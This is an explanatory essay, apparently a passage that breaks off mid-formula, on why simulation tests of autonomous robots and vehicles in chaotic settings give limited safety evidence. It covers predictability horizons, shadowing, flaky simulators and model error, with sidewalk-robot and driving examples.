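# Limits of simulation-based safety testing for AI acting in chaotic physical systems

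## What is a simulation test supposed to show?

Simulation-based safety testing means running a machine's control software in a computer model of the world, before the machine acts among people, to learn how it would behave. Makers of driverless cars, drones and delivery robots rely on it heavily, and proposed controllers for power grids or the climate would need something similar. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which require manufacturers to support their safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

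A passed test shows only what happened in a program running on a computer. Concluding from it that the system is safe on a street takes an argument with several steps, any of which can fail.

### The robot and its simulator

A delivery robot that carries groceries along a pavement must not hit pedestrians. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports on a woman who says such a robot repeatedly struck and injured her.

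The *state* of this small world is the list of numbers that describes it at one instant: where the robot is, how fast and in which direction it is rolling, and the same for every pedestrian nearby. The *controller* (or policy) is the program that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions such as steering and braking. Often it is a trained neural network. Write $x_t$ for the state at time step $t$, $y_t$ for the sensor readings and $u_t$ for the action. Then

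$$u_t = \pi(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the controller and $f$ stands for everything that physics and the pedestrian do between one step and the next. Nobody has $f$ written down. A *simulator* is a program that puts an approximation in its place, adds an approximation of the sensors, and applies the two over and over.

Each equation's output is an input to the other. If the robot brakes, its next camera picture is different, and so is the pedestrian's next step. Engineers call this kind of run a *closed loop*. Playing recorded street footage to the controller is a weaker test, because the footage doesn't change in response to what the controller does.

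*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop simulator for this sort of robot. The controllers tested take images from a single camera and output control signals or points to steer towards. The virtual pedestrians walk, stand or interact with objects until the robot reaches a certain position relative to them, which triggers a particular behaviour, such as crossing the robot's path. There are eight such behaviours, with 100 scenarios for each.

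A simulation test also needs a rule for what counts as passing. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a simulated test as a subject (here the robot's software), an environment, a task, and an *oracle*, the rule that marks the observed behaviour as right or wrong. Choosing an oracle for a sidewalk robot takes judgement, unlike choosing one for a program that adds two numbers. In the simplest *SidewalkBench* runs, which have no pedestrians, the robot fails if it touches an obstacle or leaves the sidewalk, and succeeds if it reaches its goal within 60 seconds. Under the same rule on a busy street, a robot that stopped just short of a toddler's face and then drove on could still pass. Birchler and colleagues point out that numerical safety measures do not always agree with what people perceive as safe, and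 that people still have to do part of the judging.

### The ladder of tests

Developers seldom stop at software. They work through a ladder of tests in which real parts gradually replace simulated ones.

In a software-only test, everything outside the controller is a model. Engineers call the test *software-in-the-loop* when the robot's own code runs in the simulated world, and *model-in-the-loop* when the driving logic, too, is still a computational model.

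The next stage, *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, runs real hardware in a simulated world. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a version for drones that uses the real flight controller and onboard computer but simulates the physical surroundings. This stage can reveal delays and hardware faults. It can also reveal problems caused by compressing a neural network, which engineers often have to do to fit it on the machine's processor. The compressed network may not behave like the one they developed. *Vehicle-in-the-loop* testing is an intermediate step toward fully physical testing, in which a complete vehicle moves physically while some or all of its surroundings are virtual.

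Tests on a closed track or another controlled site expose the machine to real ground, light and objects, while putting at risk only people who have agreed to be there. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes staged trials in which a park-cleaning robot detected a standing child but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. The testers also measured collision forces and found that one robot exceeded the acceptable impact force when a person drove it by remote control, because it moved faster than in its autonomous mode. A simulator's builder could easily leave out small physical details like these.

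Public operation is the top of the ladder. Here the machine meets people and situations that nobody arranged.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing experts at nine companies that work on autonomous driving. By these experts' accounts, teams go back down the ladder as the software changes. They choose a rung by the evidence they need, because a simulator good enough for testing route planning may be useless for testing vision. Lower rungs also remain useful after a team reaches higher ones, since a week on public roads may contain no child running out from behind a van, while a simulator can produce a thousand such cases in a morning.

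Developers rely heavily on simulation, mostly because realistic physical tests are expensive, slow and sometimes dangerous. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of test facilities for automated vehicles, ranks full-size vehicles as the most realistic and most expensive option, and a dangerous one if something fails during the test. Speed matters as much as cost, and simulated runs can go in parallel, overnight, after every change to the code. For cars, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and a software update can require fresh evidence. Some physical tests would also be unacceptable, such as asking a four-year-old to run in front of a prototype.

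### From "it passed" to "it is safe"

The argument from simulation is roughly that because the robot hit nobody in many simulated runs, the real robot will hit people acceptably rarely, if at all. This assumes that the runs began from states like the ones the real robot will start from, and that the computer solved the simulator's equations accurately enough. It also assumes that the equations describe the robot, the ground and the people well enough, and that the scenarios fairly represent what the robot will meet.

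Developers observe only the opening premise directly. The other four are the places where the inference can break.

A simulated run has to start from exact numbers, but the real starting state is known only through imperfect measurements. The robot's sensors might place a pedestrian 3.0 metres away when the true distance is 2.9. In most encounters this ten-centimetre error won't matter. On a crowded pavement, however, it may affect whether someone steps to the left or right of the robot, and after that the simulated and real events will have little in common. Such divergence is typical of *chaotic* systems, in which small differences grow exponentially.

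*Numerical error* arises because computers solve equations in finite steps and with rounded numbers. If a simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and a robot and a jogger approach each other at a combined 3 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 30 centimetres per step. A program that checks for contact only at those instants can miss a glancing blow. Good simulators use finer steps or better checks, which reduce the error but take more computing time. Some simulators also give different results when the same test runs twice. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish this from the gap between simulation and reality, though it makes that gap harder to measure.

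*Model error* is the error that would remain even if the computer solved its equations perfectly, because the equations describe the real system incorrectly. A robot rolling at 1.5 metres per second needs about 19 centimetres for the hardest stop its tyres allow if the coefficient of friction is 0.6, a plausible figure for dry paving. On wet leaves, with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs about 57 centimetres. A simulator that assumes dry paving everywhere can therefore pass a robot that would hit people on wet leaves, and finer time steps will not fix this. Friction is also one of the easier things to model. Birchler and colleagues list others that robot simulators reproduce badly, including slack in gears, noise and delay in sensors, and the reflections and textures in rendered images. Pedestrians are presumably the hardest part to model, since there are no accepted equations for how people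 behave.

A simulation test also depends on the choice of scenarios. On 26 October 2026, at about six in the evening, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship Technologies, which operates the robot, blamed an unlucky combination of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. The company's chief operating officer added that a light sensor had not worked properly and that exceptions do happen, according to IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026).

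If Starship's explanation is right, a tester would have had to imagine that junction after dark, from the height of the robot's camera, with the advertisement switched on. Even that might not have been enough, because a simulator that renders glare poorly could have given the controller a clear picture of a red light, and the simulated robot would have waited at the kerb. The simulated light sensor would also have worked, unless someone had chosen to simulate a fault in it. The four sources of error are separate in principle, but a single accident can involve several of them, and it can be hard to say afterwards which one a better test should have fixed. The experts whom Song and colleagues interviewed keep adding scenarios from road data and automatic generators, but they knew of no established method for telling when they had enough.

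Simulator errors can make a system look safer or less safe than it is. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the first case *false confidence*, where simulated conditions are easier than real ones and hide real failures, and the second *false alarms*, where the simulator produces failures that would never occur outside it. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence hurts people and is harder to notice, because a hidden failure leaves nothing in the test log to investigate.

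### Three kinds of safety claim

How much these errors matter depends on what the developer wants to claim. Let $d(t)$ be the distance between the robot and the nearest person at time $t$.

An *exact prediction* is about a particular moment, for example that at second 10 the robot will be at a given spot and $d(10)$ will be 2.1 metres, give or take a few centimetres. A *rate* is about a large number of trips, for example that the robot hits someone on fewer than one trip in a million. A *limit* is about every moment of every trip, for example that $d(t)$ never falls below half a metre.

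Exact predictions, rates and limits need different kinds of evidence. One real run can refute an exact prediction. Testing a rate requires counting outcomes over many trips, with rain, darkness and running children in about the same proportions as in the real world. One counterexample is enough to refute a limit, but establishing it requires a proof that covers every state the system can reach, because after any finite number of passed runs, the next starting state might still lead to a failure.

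The claims are also more independent than they look. A robot's exact path may be hopeless to predict even when a limit on its behaviour holds, just as a tether limits where a goat can go however unpredictably it wanders. Conversely, a developer who shows that a simulated path closely matches a real one for ten seconds has supported an exact prediction, but has given almost no evidence for a claim of one accident in a million trips.

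Limits need careful wording. A robot cannot by itself guarantee that it will never be within half a metre of a person, because a person can walk up to it while it is parked. The developer has to choose a weaker limit, such as "never moving while a person is within half a metre", or add an assumption about how fast people approach. In both cases, the guarantee depends on its assumptions being true.

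*SidewalkBench* reports a failure rate as its main result. On the benchmark's long routes, the best of the nine controllers that Liu and colleagues tested still failed 0.68 times per 100 metres, or about seven times in a one-kilometre delivery. Failures include freezing on the spot and straying off the path, so this is not a collision rate. It applies to the benchmark's own routes and virtual pedestrians, and using it to estimate the rate in an actual city would require all four of the unobserved premises. The new United Nations rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. This requirement is also most naturally read as being about rates, although a regulator could apply it to a single manoeuvre on a track.

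### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between two easily confused tasks. *Verification* means checking whether a system meets its specification, while *validation* means checking whether the specification and the model behind the tests fit the world. If a specification requires a robot to keep half a metre of clearance, and the robot does so in every simulated run, the runs are evidence for verification within the simulator. Validation involves checking whether half a metre is the right distance and whether the simulated pavement resembles a real one.

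The distinction between verification and validation also applies to the simulator. Verification checks that its code solves its own equations correctly, so numerical error is a verification problem. Model error, unrealistic starting states and badly chosen scenarios are validation problems, and finding them requires comparing the simulator with measurements from outside it. That comparison is never quite complete. *From FAIR to CURE* (2025), a set of guidelines for models in biology, describes validation as a measure of confidence more than a statement of truth, and this applies equally to a simulated street.

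The European Union's type-approval rule for driverless systems (EUR-Lex) sets out criteria for assessing the validation results that manufacturers obtain from virtual tools, and the United Nations rules require those tools to meet strict credibility criteria. Such criteria are hard to meet in practice. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for judging a simulator's credibility and finds that they rely largely on what the model's supplier declares, with few independent checks. All five also assess one model at a time, but a full simulator combines models of tyres, motors, cameras and traffic, often from different firms. The measurements needed to validate the full simulator frequently do not exist or belong to a company that will not share them.

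The specification also needs validating, and a better simulator cannot do that. The people hurt in Tallinn were standing in a bus, so a test whose only rule was that the robot must not hit a pedestrian would have passed that run. One engineer whom Song and colleagues interviewed builds formal safety arguments, in which each claim rests on stated evidence. The engineer still finds it difficult to settle the top-level claim, that the vehicle is "safe enough", because it may depend on ethical, legal and organisational judgement.

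## What does sensitivity to initial conditions rule out?

Small measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, which makes simulation useless for testing some safety claims about the system, but not all of them.

### A forecast restarted from rounded numbers

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across sensitivity to initial conditions in 1961 while working on a different problem. According to Emanuel's (2011) biographical memoir, *Edward Norton Lorenz*, a number of forecasters then believed that linear regression on past data would predict the weather at least as well as solving the equations of air motion. Lorenz doubted this, and to test it he needed artificial weather that never repeated itself. He generated it by running 12 equations on an early desktop computer.

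Lorenz stopped the machine to look more closely at one solution, typed in the 12 numbers from an earlier line of the printout, and restarted it. An hour later, the new weather did not match the old. The computer worked with six decimal places but printed only three, so Lorenz had typed in, for example, 0.506 where the machine had held 0.506127. The two runs agreed for the first few steps, then drifted apart until they differed as much as any two states picked at random.

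Nothing in the program was random, and the same input always gave the same output. The rounding alone had changed the weather.

*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) showed the same sensitivity in only three equations, a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below. The paper also explains why this sensitivity should be common. A system that stays within bounds must eventually return very close to an earlier state. If nearby states stayed close together, the system would then roughly repeat its past. So if the system never settles into repetition, nearby states cannot stay close (leaving aside transient effects that die out).

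### The predictability horizon

Suppose two runs start a small distance $\delta$ apart. In a chaotic system, for as long as the distance stays small, it grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

The rate $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the exact definition:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\delta\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta}.$$

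The inner limit shrinks the initial error so that it stays small however long it grows, and the outer limit averages that growth over a very long path. If $\lambda$ is negative, errors shrink, as they do for a pendulum that friction brings to rest. A positive $\lambda$ in a bounded system is the usual sign of chaos.

Now let $\Delta$ be the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful. The forecast fails at the time $T$ when $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Taking logarithms gives the *predictability horizon*:

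$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Suppose a crowded pavement has $\lambda = 2$ per second, a figure invented for illustration. A sensor locates a pedestrian to within 1 millimetre, and the forecast stops being useful once it is wrong by 1 metre. The ratio $\Delta/\delta$ is 1,000, its natural logarithm is about 6.9, and the horizon is about 3.5 seconds. If the sensor were accurate to a micrometre, the ratio would be a million and the horizon about 6.9 seconds. The thousandfold improvement in measurement only doubles the horizon, and halving $\lambda$ would do the same with the original sensor.

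These figures are rough. Valadão and colleagues point out that the formula strictly holds only while both $\delta$ and $\Delta$ are very small compared with the system's full range. On a pavement 3 metres wide, 1 metre is not small. The exponent is also an average, so two simulated pedestrians may walk almost identically for several seconds and then separate within one step, when one passes left of the robot and the other passes right.

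### Flows with many scales

According to the formula, a forecaster can reach any horizon by measuring precisely enough, although the precision required soon becomes absurd. In his 1963 paper, Lorenz left open the length of the atmosphere's horizon and allowed that it could be ["a few days or a few centuries"]. In 1969 he made the more radical proposal that some fluid systems that obey fixed laws might have a horizon that no reduction of the initial error could lengthen. Such systems would be "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", in a phrase that Valadão and colleagues quote.

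The argument depends on eddies of many sizes, with small ones turning over faster than large ones. An error in a small eddy spoils the forecast of that eddy in about the time it takes to turn over once. The spoiled eddy then disturbs eddies twice its size, those disturb eddies twice as large again, and so on upwards. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 0.63 times as long to turn over. If the largest eddies take one day, an error that starts in infinitely small ones reaches them after

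$$1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots \approx 2.7 \text{ days}.$$

The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms. If forecasters knew every eddy down to about one five-hundredth the size of the largest, extending their knowledge to eddies a thousand times smaller would add about 38 minutes to the horizon. All possible improvements after that would add less than half a minute in total. On the pavement, by contrast, every thousandfold improvement adds the same 3.5 seconds.

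In ordinary chaos, all sufficiently small errors grow at the same rate. In a flow with many scales, smaller errors grow faster. Valadão and colleagues express this with a growth rate $\lambda(s)$ that depends on the size $s$ of the error, so that the horizon becomes

$$T \sim \int_{\delta}^{\Delta} \frac{ds}{\lambda(s)\,s}.$$

If $\lambda$ is constant, the integral is again logarithmic and goes to infinity as $\delta$ goes to zero. In turbulence, $\lambda(s)$ is roughly $c/s^2$ for some constant $c$, and the integral is $(\Delta^2-\delta^2)/2c$, so even with $\delta = 0$ the horizon is only $\Delta^2/2c$. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) states more generally that the horizon is finite if the growth rate rises fast enough as errors shrink.

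Real air has internal friction, which smooths out the smallest eddies. Errors below that scale grow as in ordinary chaos, so better measurement helps again in principle, but not in practice. For typical winds, the estimate by Valadão and colleagues implies that lengthening the forecast by one turnover of the largest eddies would mean shrinking the initial error by a factor with nearly 14,000 digits. The random motion of molecules would swamp measurements long before they reached that precision. Friction can also shrink a very small disturbance before it can grow. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue for this reason that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, and they treat that question as separate from sensitivity to initial conditions.

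In Lorenz's 1969 model, the prediction horizon is about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, meteorologists widely accept the theory but have been less happy with the model, mainly because it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution from basic turbulence. Theorists also disagree about the mathematical origin of the limit. *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) traces it to the equations for a fluid without friction and disputes an earlier account based on the equations with friction.

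Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that, in practice, regional forecasts may often fail because of these large errors, which better observations could reduce, rather than because of errors from the smallest scales.

A delivery robot among pedestrians is probably closer to ordinary chaos, while a drone in gusty air or a controller meant to steer the weather has to deal with eddies of many sizes.

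### What stays predictable

A system can be hopeless to forecast and still have statistics that mathematicians know exactly. One of the simplest examples is a rule that takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and replaces it with $4x(1-x)$, over and over. Two starts that differ by 0.001 soon have nothing to do with each other:

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
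| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

A change of variable shows why. Write $x = \sin^2\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees. Then

$$4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2(2\theta),$$

so each step simply doubles the angle, and doubles any error in it. The Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2$ per step. (Lorenz's 1963 paper uses the same rule in another form, to idealise how successive peaks in the convection model follow one another.) After 50 steps an initial error has grown by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about a million billion. To forecast $x$ at step 50 to within 0.1, one would need the starting value to about sixteen decimal places, and no robot's sensor comes close.

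For almost every starting value, however, the doubling spreads the angles evenly between 0 and 90 degrees in the long run, once angles beyond 90 degrees are folded back into that range. The value of $x$ is above 0.9 when the angle is above 71.6 degrees. That leaves 18.4 degrees out of 90, so $x$ exceeds 0.9 on about 20% of steps. The full long-run distribution has the density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}.$$

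Some starts are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the rule maps to itself, but a start drawn at random has zero probability of being one of them.

It is also easy to prove that $x$ never leaves the range from 0 to 1 if it starts there, because $4x(1-x)$ is between 0 and 1 for every $x$ in that range. Suppose a machine followed this equation and failed whenever $x$ passed 0.9. Nobody could predict from a measured starting value whether it would fail at step 50, but an engineer could still state its failure rate and guarantee that $x$ would never reach 1.1.

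### Ensembles and long-run statistics

Measurement errors leave many states that might be the true one, as Lorenz (2005) notes in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*. An *ensemble* is a set of simulated runs that start from different ones of these states. It is a useful middle option between an exact forecast and a long-run average. Lorenz proposed the method for weather forecasting in the 1960s, and Emanuel notes that all the leading forecasting centres now use it. The average of the runs is usually a better forecast than any single run, and their spread indicates how reliable that average is.

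Suppose someone measures the starting value for the rule $4x(1-x)$ as 0.300, give or take 0.001, and simulates a thousand starting values spread across that range. At step 5, every run is between about 0.07 and 0.11, so the forecast is still usable. By step 20, the runs are scattered between 0 and 1, and about 20% are above 0.9. That matches the long-run proportion, so the original measurement no longer helps. An ensemble can therefore show where the forecast horizon is, which is useful because the horizon varies from case to case. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) describes the rapid spread of atmospheric errors from small scales to large ones as intermittent, and reports that ensembles can warn of it.

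A tester could simulate one encounter between a delivery robot and a pedestrian a thousand times, varying the pedestrian's starting position according to the sensor's known errors. If the robot touches the pedestrian in 30 of the runs, the estimated chance of contact is 3%, provided the simulator is accurate about everything else. *Beyond chaos* (2025) calls such probabilities, rather than a single certain future, the proper goal of classical physics.

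Imperial College London's *Computation and the real world* notes that averages over time can be insensitive to the starting state, but this is not true of every system. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, calls a system *transitive* if it has only one stable set of long-run statistics. An *intransitive* system has two or more, and the starting state may determine which one prevails forever. Lorenz was most interested in an intermediate type, the *almost intransitive* system, which behaves one way for a long time and then switches to another. The climate may be an example, with its ice ages and the warmer periods between them.

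A crowd in a station passage could plausibly behave like this too. It might flow freely for hours, jam after one chance blockage, and stay jammed. A tester who simulated only the free-flowing hours would get a very steady but wrong failure rate for the robot. The crowd's slowness to switch between flowing and jamming would make the rate steady and the sample unrepresentative. Lorenz similarly concluded that the easier it is to predict a climate model's next month or century from the present one, the longer the model has to run before its averages are reliable.

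The statistics also apply only to a particular set of conditions. Lorenz distinguished between predicting how the climate will drift over time and predicting how its statistics would differ if, for example, the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. A robot's failure rate could likewise change when the company doubles the number of robots on a street, or when pedestrians learn that the robots always give way. Rounding and modelling mistakes can also make a simulator's statistics differ from the real ones.

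### "Chaotic, therefore untestable"

Sensitivity to initial conditions rules out exact predictions beyond the prediction horizon. An engineer who replays a logged accident in a simulator should not expect the simulated pedestrians to match the paths of the real ones for long, and a mismatch is weak evidence against the simulator.

Many of the exact predictions that matter cover only a short time, though. On dry paving, a robot rolling at 1.5 metres per second can stop about a quarter of a second after the brakes engage. With $\lambda = 2$ per second, a 10-centimetre error in a pedestrian's position grows to about 17 centimetres in that time, which a tester can allow for. The robot also remeasures the pedestrian's position many times a second, so it never has to rely on a ten-second forecast made from old data.

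Estimating a failure rate doesn't require forecasting individual runs. If the system has one set of long-run statistics, and the runs are long and varied enough to sample it, chaos doesn't prevent testers from estimating the rate within the simulator. An unrepresentative sample or a wrong model can still ruin the estimate, as it can in non-chaotic systems.

Chaos can make predictions of individual paths useless as evidence, but proofs that don't depend on such predictions can still hold. Lorenz's 1963 paper contains one for the three-equation convection model. It uses a quantity similar to energy. When this quantity is large enough, friction removes it faster than heating can supply it, so every path must eventually enter a bounded region and stay there.

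Passed runs are a much poorer basis for a limit. If errors shrink over time, a tester can infer from one passed run what would happen from every start close to it, and a reasonably fine grid of starts can cover all the possibilities. But with $\lambda = 2$ per second, neighbouring runs move apart by a factor of about 500 million in ten seconds. To predict them to within 10 centimetres from the passed runs, the tester would need starts about 0.2 nanometres apart, roughly the width of an atom, and no test programme could run that many.

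## What do approximation errors add?

Even if a simulation starts from a perfect measurement, each step adds numerical error and model error. In a chaotic system, these errors grow exponentially, just as an error in the starting state does. A ten-second run in steps of a hundredth of a second adds new errors a thousand times.

### How a wrong path can still be useful

Let $f$ be the exact rule that takes a simulator from one state to the next. Because of rounding, the computed states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ follow the rule only approximately:

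$$|x_{n+1} - f(x_n)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The computed path soon becomes unrelated to the exact path from $x_0$, but it may stay close to an exact path from a different starting point. The *shadowing lemma* guarantees this for a class of systems called *hyperbolic*. For any distance $\delta > 0$, there is an $\varepsilon$ small enough that every computed path stays within $\delta$ of some exact path for as long as the run lasts.

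The angle-doubling rule $4x(1-x)$ shows how this is possible. Doubling magnifies errors, but tracing a path backwards means halving, which shrinks them. Suppose the computed angles follow $\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n + e_n$, where no rounding error $e_n$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. Take the exact path $\varphi$ that ends at the computed final angle, and trace it back one halving at a time. The gap $d_n = \varphi_n - \theta_n$ then obeys

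$$d_n = \frac{d_{n+1} + e_n}{2}.$$

The gap is zero at the end, so at earlier steps it cannot exceed $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/4 + \varepsilon/8 + \dots = \varepsilon$. Even over a million steps, some exact path stays within one rounding error of the computed one.

In a hyperbolic system, every small displacement splits into a part that stretches steadily and a part that shrinks steadily. The number of stretching directions is the same everywhere, and the stretching and shrinking directions never coincide. The lemma's proof controls errors in the shrinking directions by working forwards, and errors in the stretching directions by working backwards, as above.

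The shadowing path starts from a different state than the one the tester chose, so the lemma doesn't help with exact predictions, but it does help with estimating rates. *Violation of hyperbolicity via unstable dimension variability in a chain* (2012) treats the existence of a shadow as a sign that statistics computed from the run are valid. A shadow also makes individual failures more credible. If a simulated robot comes ten centimetres too close to a pedestrian, and the shadow stays within a millimetre of the simulated path, the simulator's equations do lead to that failure from some starting state.

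Even in hyperbolic systems, the shadow may be a very unusual path. Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, warn that a shadowing path can look chaotic and still be unphysical. Angle doubling is again a simple example. If a program stores the angle as a binary fraction of the circle, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, and after about 55 steps no digits remain and the angle stays at zero. The program never rounds, so the computed path is an exact path of the system, but almost no real starting angle would behave like that.

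The bigger problem is that most chaotic systems of physical interest are not hyperbolic, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020). In some, the stretching and shrinking directions line up at certain points. *Unstable dimension variability and synchronization of chaotic systems* classes these as moderately difficult, because shadows still last for a long but limited time. In severe cases, the number of stretching directions changes along the path. Shadows may then fail quickly, and the computed statistics can also be wrong. *Spatial symmetry invariance of three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2026) cites a system with only two degrees of freedom in which extremely small numerical noise produced large errors in the averages. That paper's author knew of no practical way to find shadows for turbulent flows.

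A robot that bumps into things is even further from meeting the lemma's conditions. The standard version assumes that the rule is smooth and can be run backwards. Impacts aren't smooth, because they change velocities abruptly, and they can't always be run backwards, because a ball at rest on the floor could have fallen from any height. For such systems, a tester can repeat the whole set of runs with smaller steps and higher precision and see whether the failure rate changes. A steady rate suggests, but doesn't prove, that approximation errors have little effect on it.

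### Tests that pass once and fail the next time

Lorenz's computer always gave the same output for the same input, but many modern simulators don't. Engineers call a test *flaky* if it can pass on one run and fail on another with nothing changed.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that rounding alone does not make repeated runs differ, because a processor that follows the usual standard makes the same rounding error each time. Results can differ when the order of the calculations changes. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. A simulator that divides its work among several processors may add numbers in whatever order the results arrive, which can depend on what else the computer is doing. With the illustrative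 exponent of 2 per second, a difference of $10^{-16}$ metres would grow to a metre in about 18 seconds.

Many driving simulators run on game engines. Some engines match the length of each physics step to the time the last frame took, to keep the picture smooth on any player's machine, so a slow frame changes the simulated physics. Delays in messages between programs have a similar effect. If a camera image reaches the controller a few milliseconds late, the controller brakes late and the next image is different.

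Chance and colleagues measured the result in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They ran each of six T-junction scenarios 1,000 times, with cars and pedestrians following fixed routes and no self-driving software involved. They also gave the computer other work to see whether a heavy load mattered. When only pedestrians were present, their positions varied between runs by less than a billionth of a millimetre. When a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of a car's position reached 59 centimetres. About five seconds later, the position of a second car not involved in the collision also began to vary.

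The team had decided beforehand to tolerate deviations of up to 1 centimetre. CARLA stayed within that limit only if they discarded everything after a collision and kept the computer's load at or below 75%. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres, so a tester who stopped at 100 runs could easily have missed all three and concluded that the simulator was repeatable.

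These differences in position don't always change a test's verdict. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) generated random driving tests for five combinations of simulator and driving software. They ran each test ten times with the controllable sources of randomness fixed, and counted the tests whose verdict changed between runs. For each combination, the table shows the requirement whose verdict changed in the most tests.

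| Simulator and driving software | Tests | Requirement | Tests with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | Distance from kerb and fixed objects | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several separate modules) | 1,000 | Distance from other vehicles | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | Staying in lane | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | Distance from other vehicles | 74% |
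| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty one-lane road | 1,000 | Staying in lane | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driving software, so the difference must come mainly from the traffic, the richer surroundings and the requirement. Amini and colleagues suspect that the controller also matters, and that a single large network may react more strongly to slight differences between images than a system that ends in a conventional controller.

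A single run of a flaky test can miss a failure. In a comparison using Pylot, ten runs of each test exposed 66 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while single runs exposed 19. If a test fails on 10% of runs, a single run will miss the failure 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time.

Some researchers discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with the 1% to 5% it found. This is risky because the discarded tests may include close encounters, where a small difference would change the outcome. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics (the street disappeared). Most of the others showed ordinary driving that turned out differently between runs, or a car that became unstable.

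A simulator can be repeatable. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator than CARLA, and every repeat was identical. They also ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, and in 40 of them the number of safety violations differed between runs. In one, the car met another at a four-way stop, and depending on the run it drove through safely, collided, got stuck, or got stuck and then hit several vehicles. The comparison is not like-for-like, because the MetaDrive tests used different driving software and had no pedestrians. The CARLA version was also old.

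Repeatability makes faults much easier to find. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages inside a driving system during a full simulation and replays them to the route-planning module alone. The replays reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) instead cuts a failing test down to its last part, rerunning each shortened version up to 30 times to check that the failure still occurs. The shortened tests, including some for a small wheeled rover, often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. That makes sense in a chaotic system, since a run that starts just before the failure has less time to diverge.

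But a repeatable simulator can give false confidence. If 30% of nearly identical encounters end in a collision, the test may still pass every time, because the simulator always runs the same encounter. Testers still have to run it from many slightly different starting conditions. Random variation from a simulator that isn't repeatable can't replace this, because the share of collisions may depend on how busy the computer was.

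### Contact, friction and impact

A rigid object's motion is fairly easy to simulate between collisions. When the object hits something, its velocity can change drastically within milliseconds. The forces involved depend on tiny deformations of both surfaces. Simulating those deformations takes very small time steps, so robot simulators approximate the collision forces instead.

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three of them. Drake treats a contact as a stiff spring with damping, and lets objects overlap slightly. If the overlap is $\delta$ and is growing at the rate $\dot\delta$, the force pushing the objects apart is

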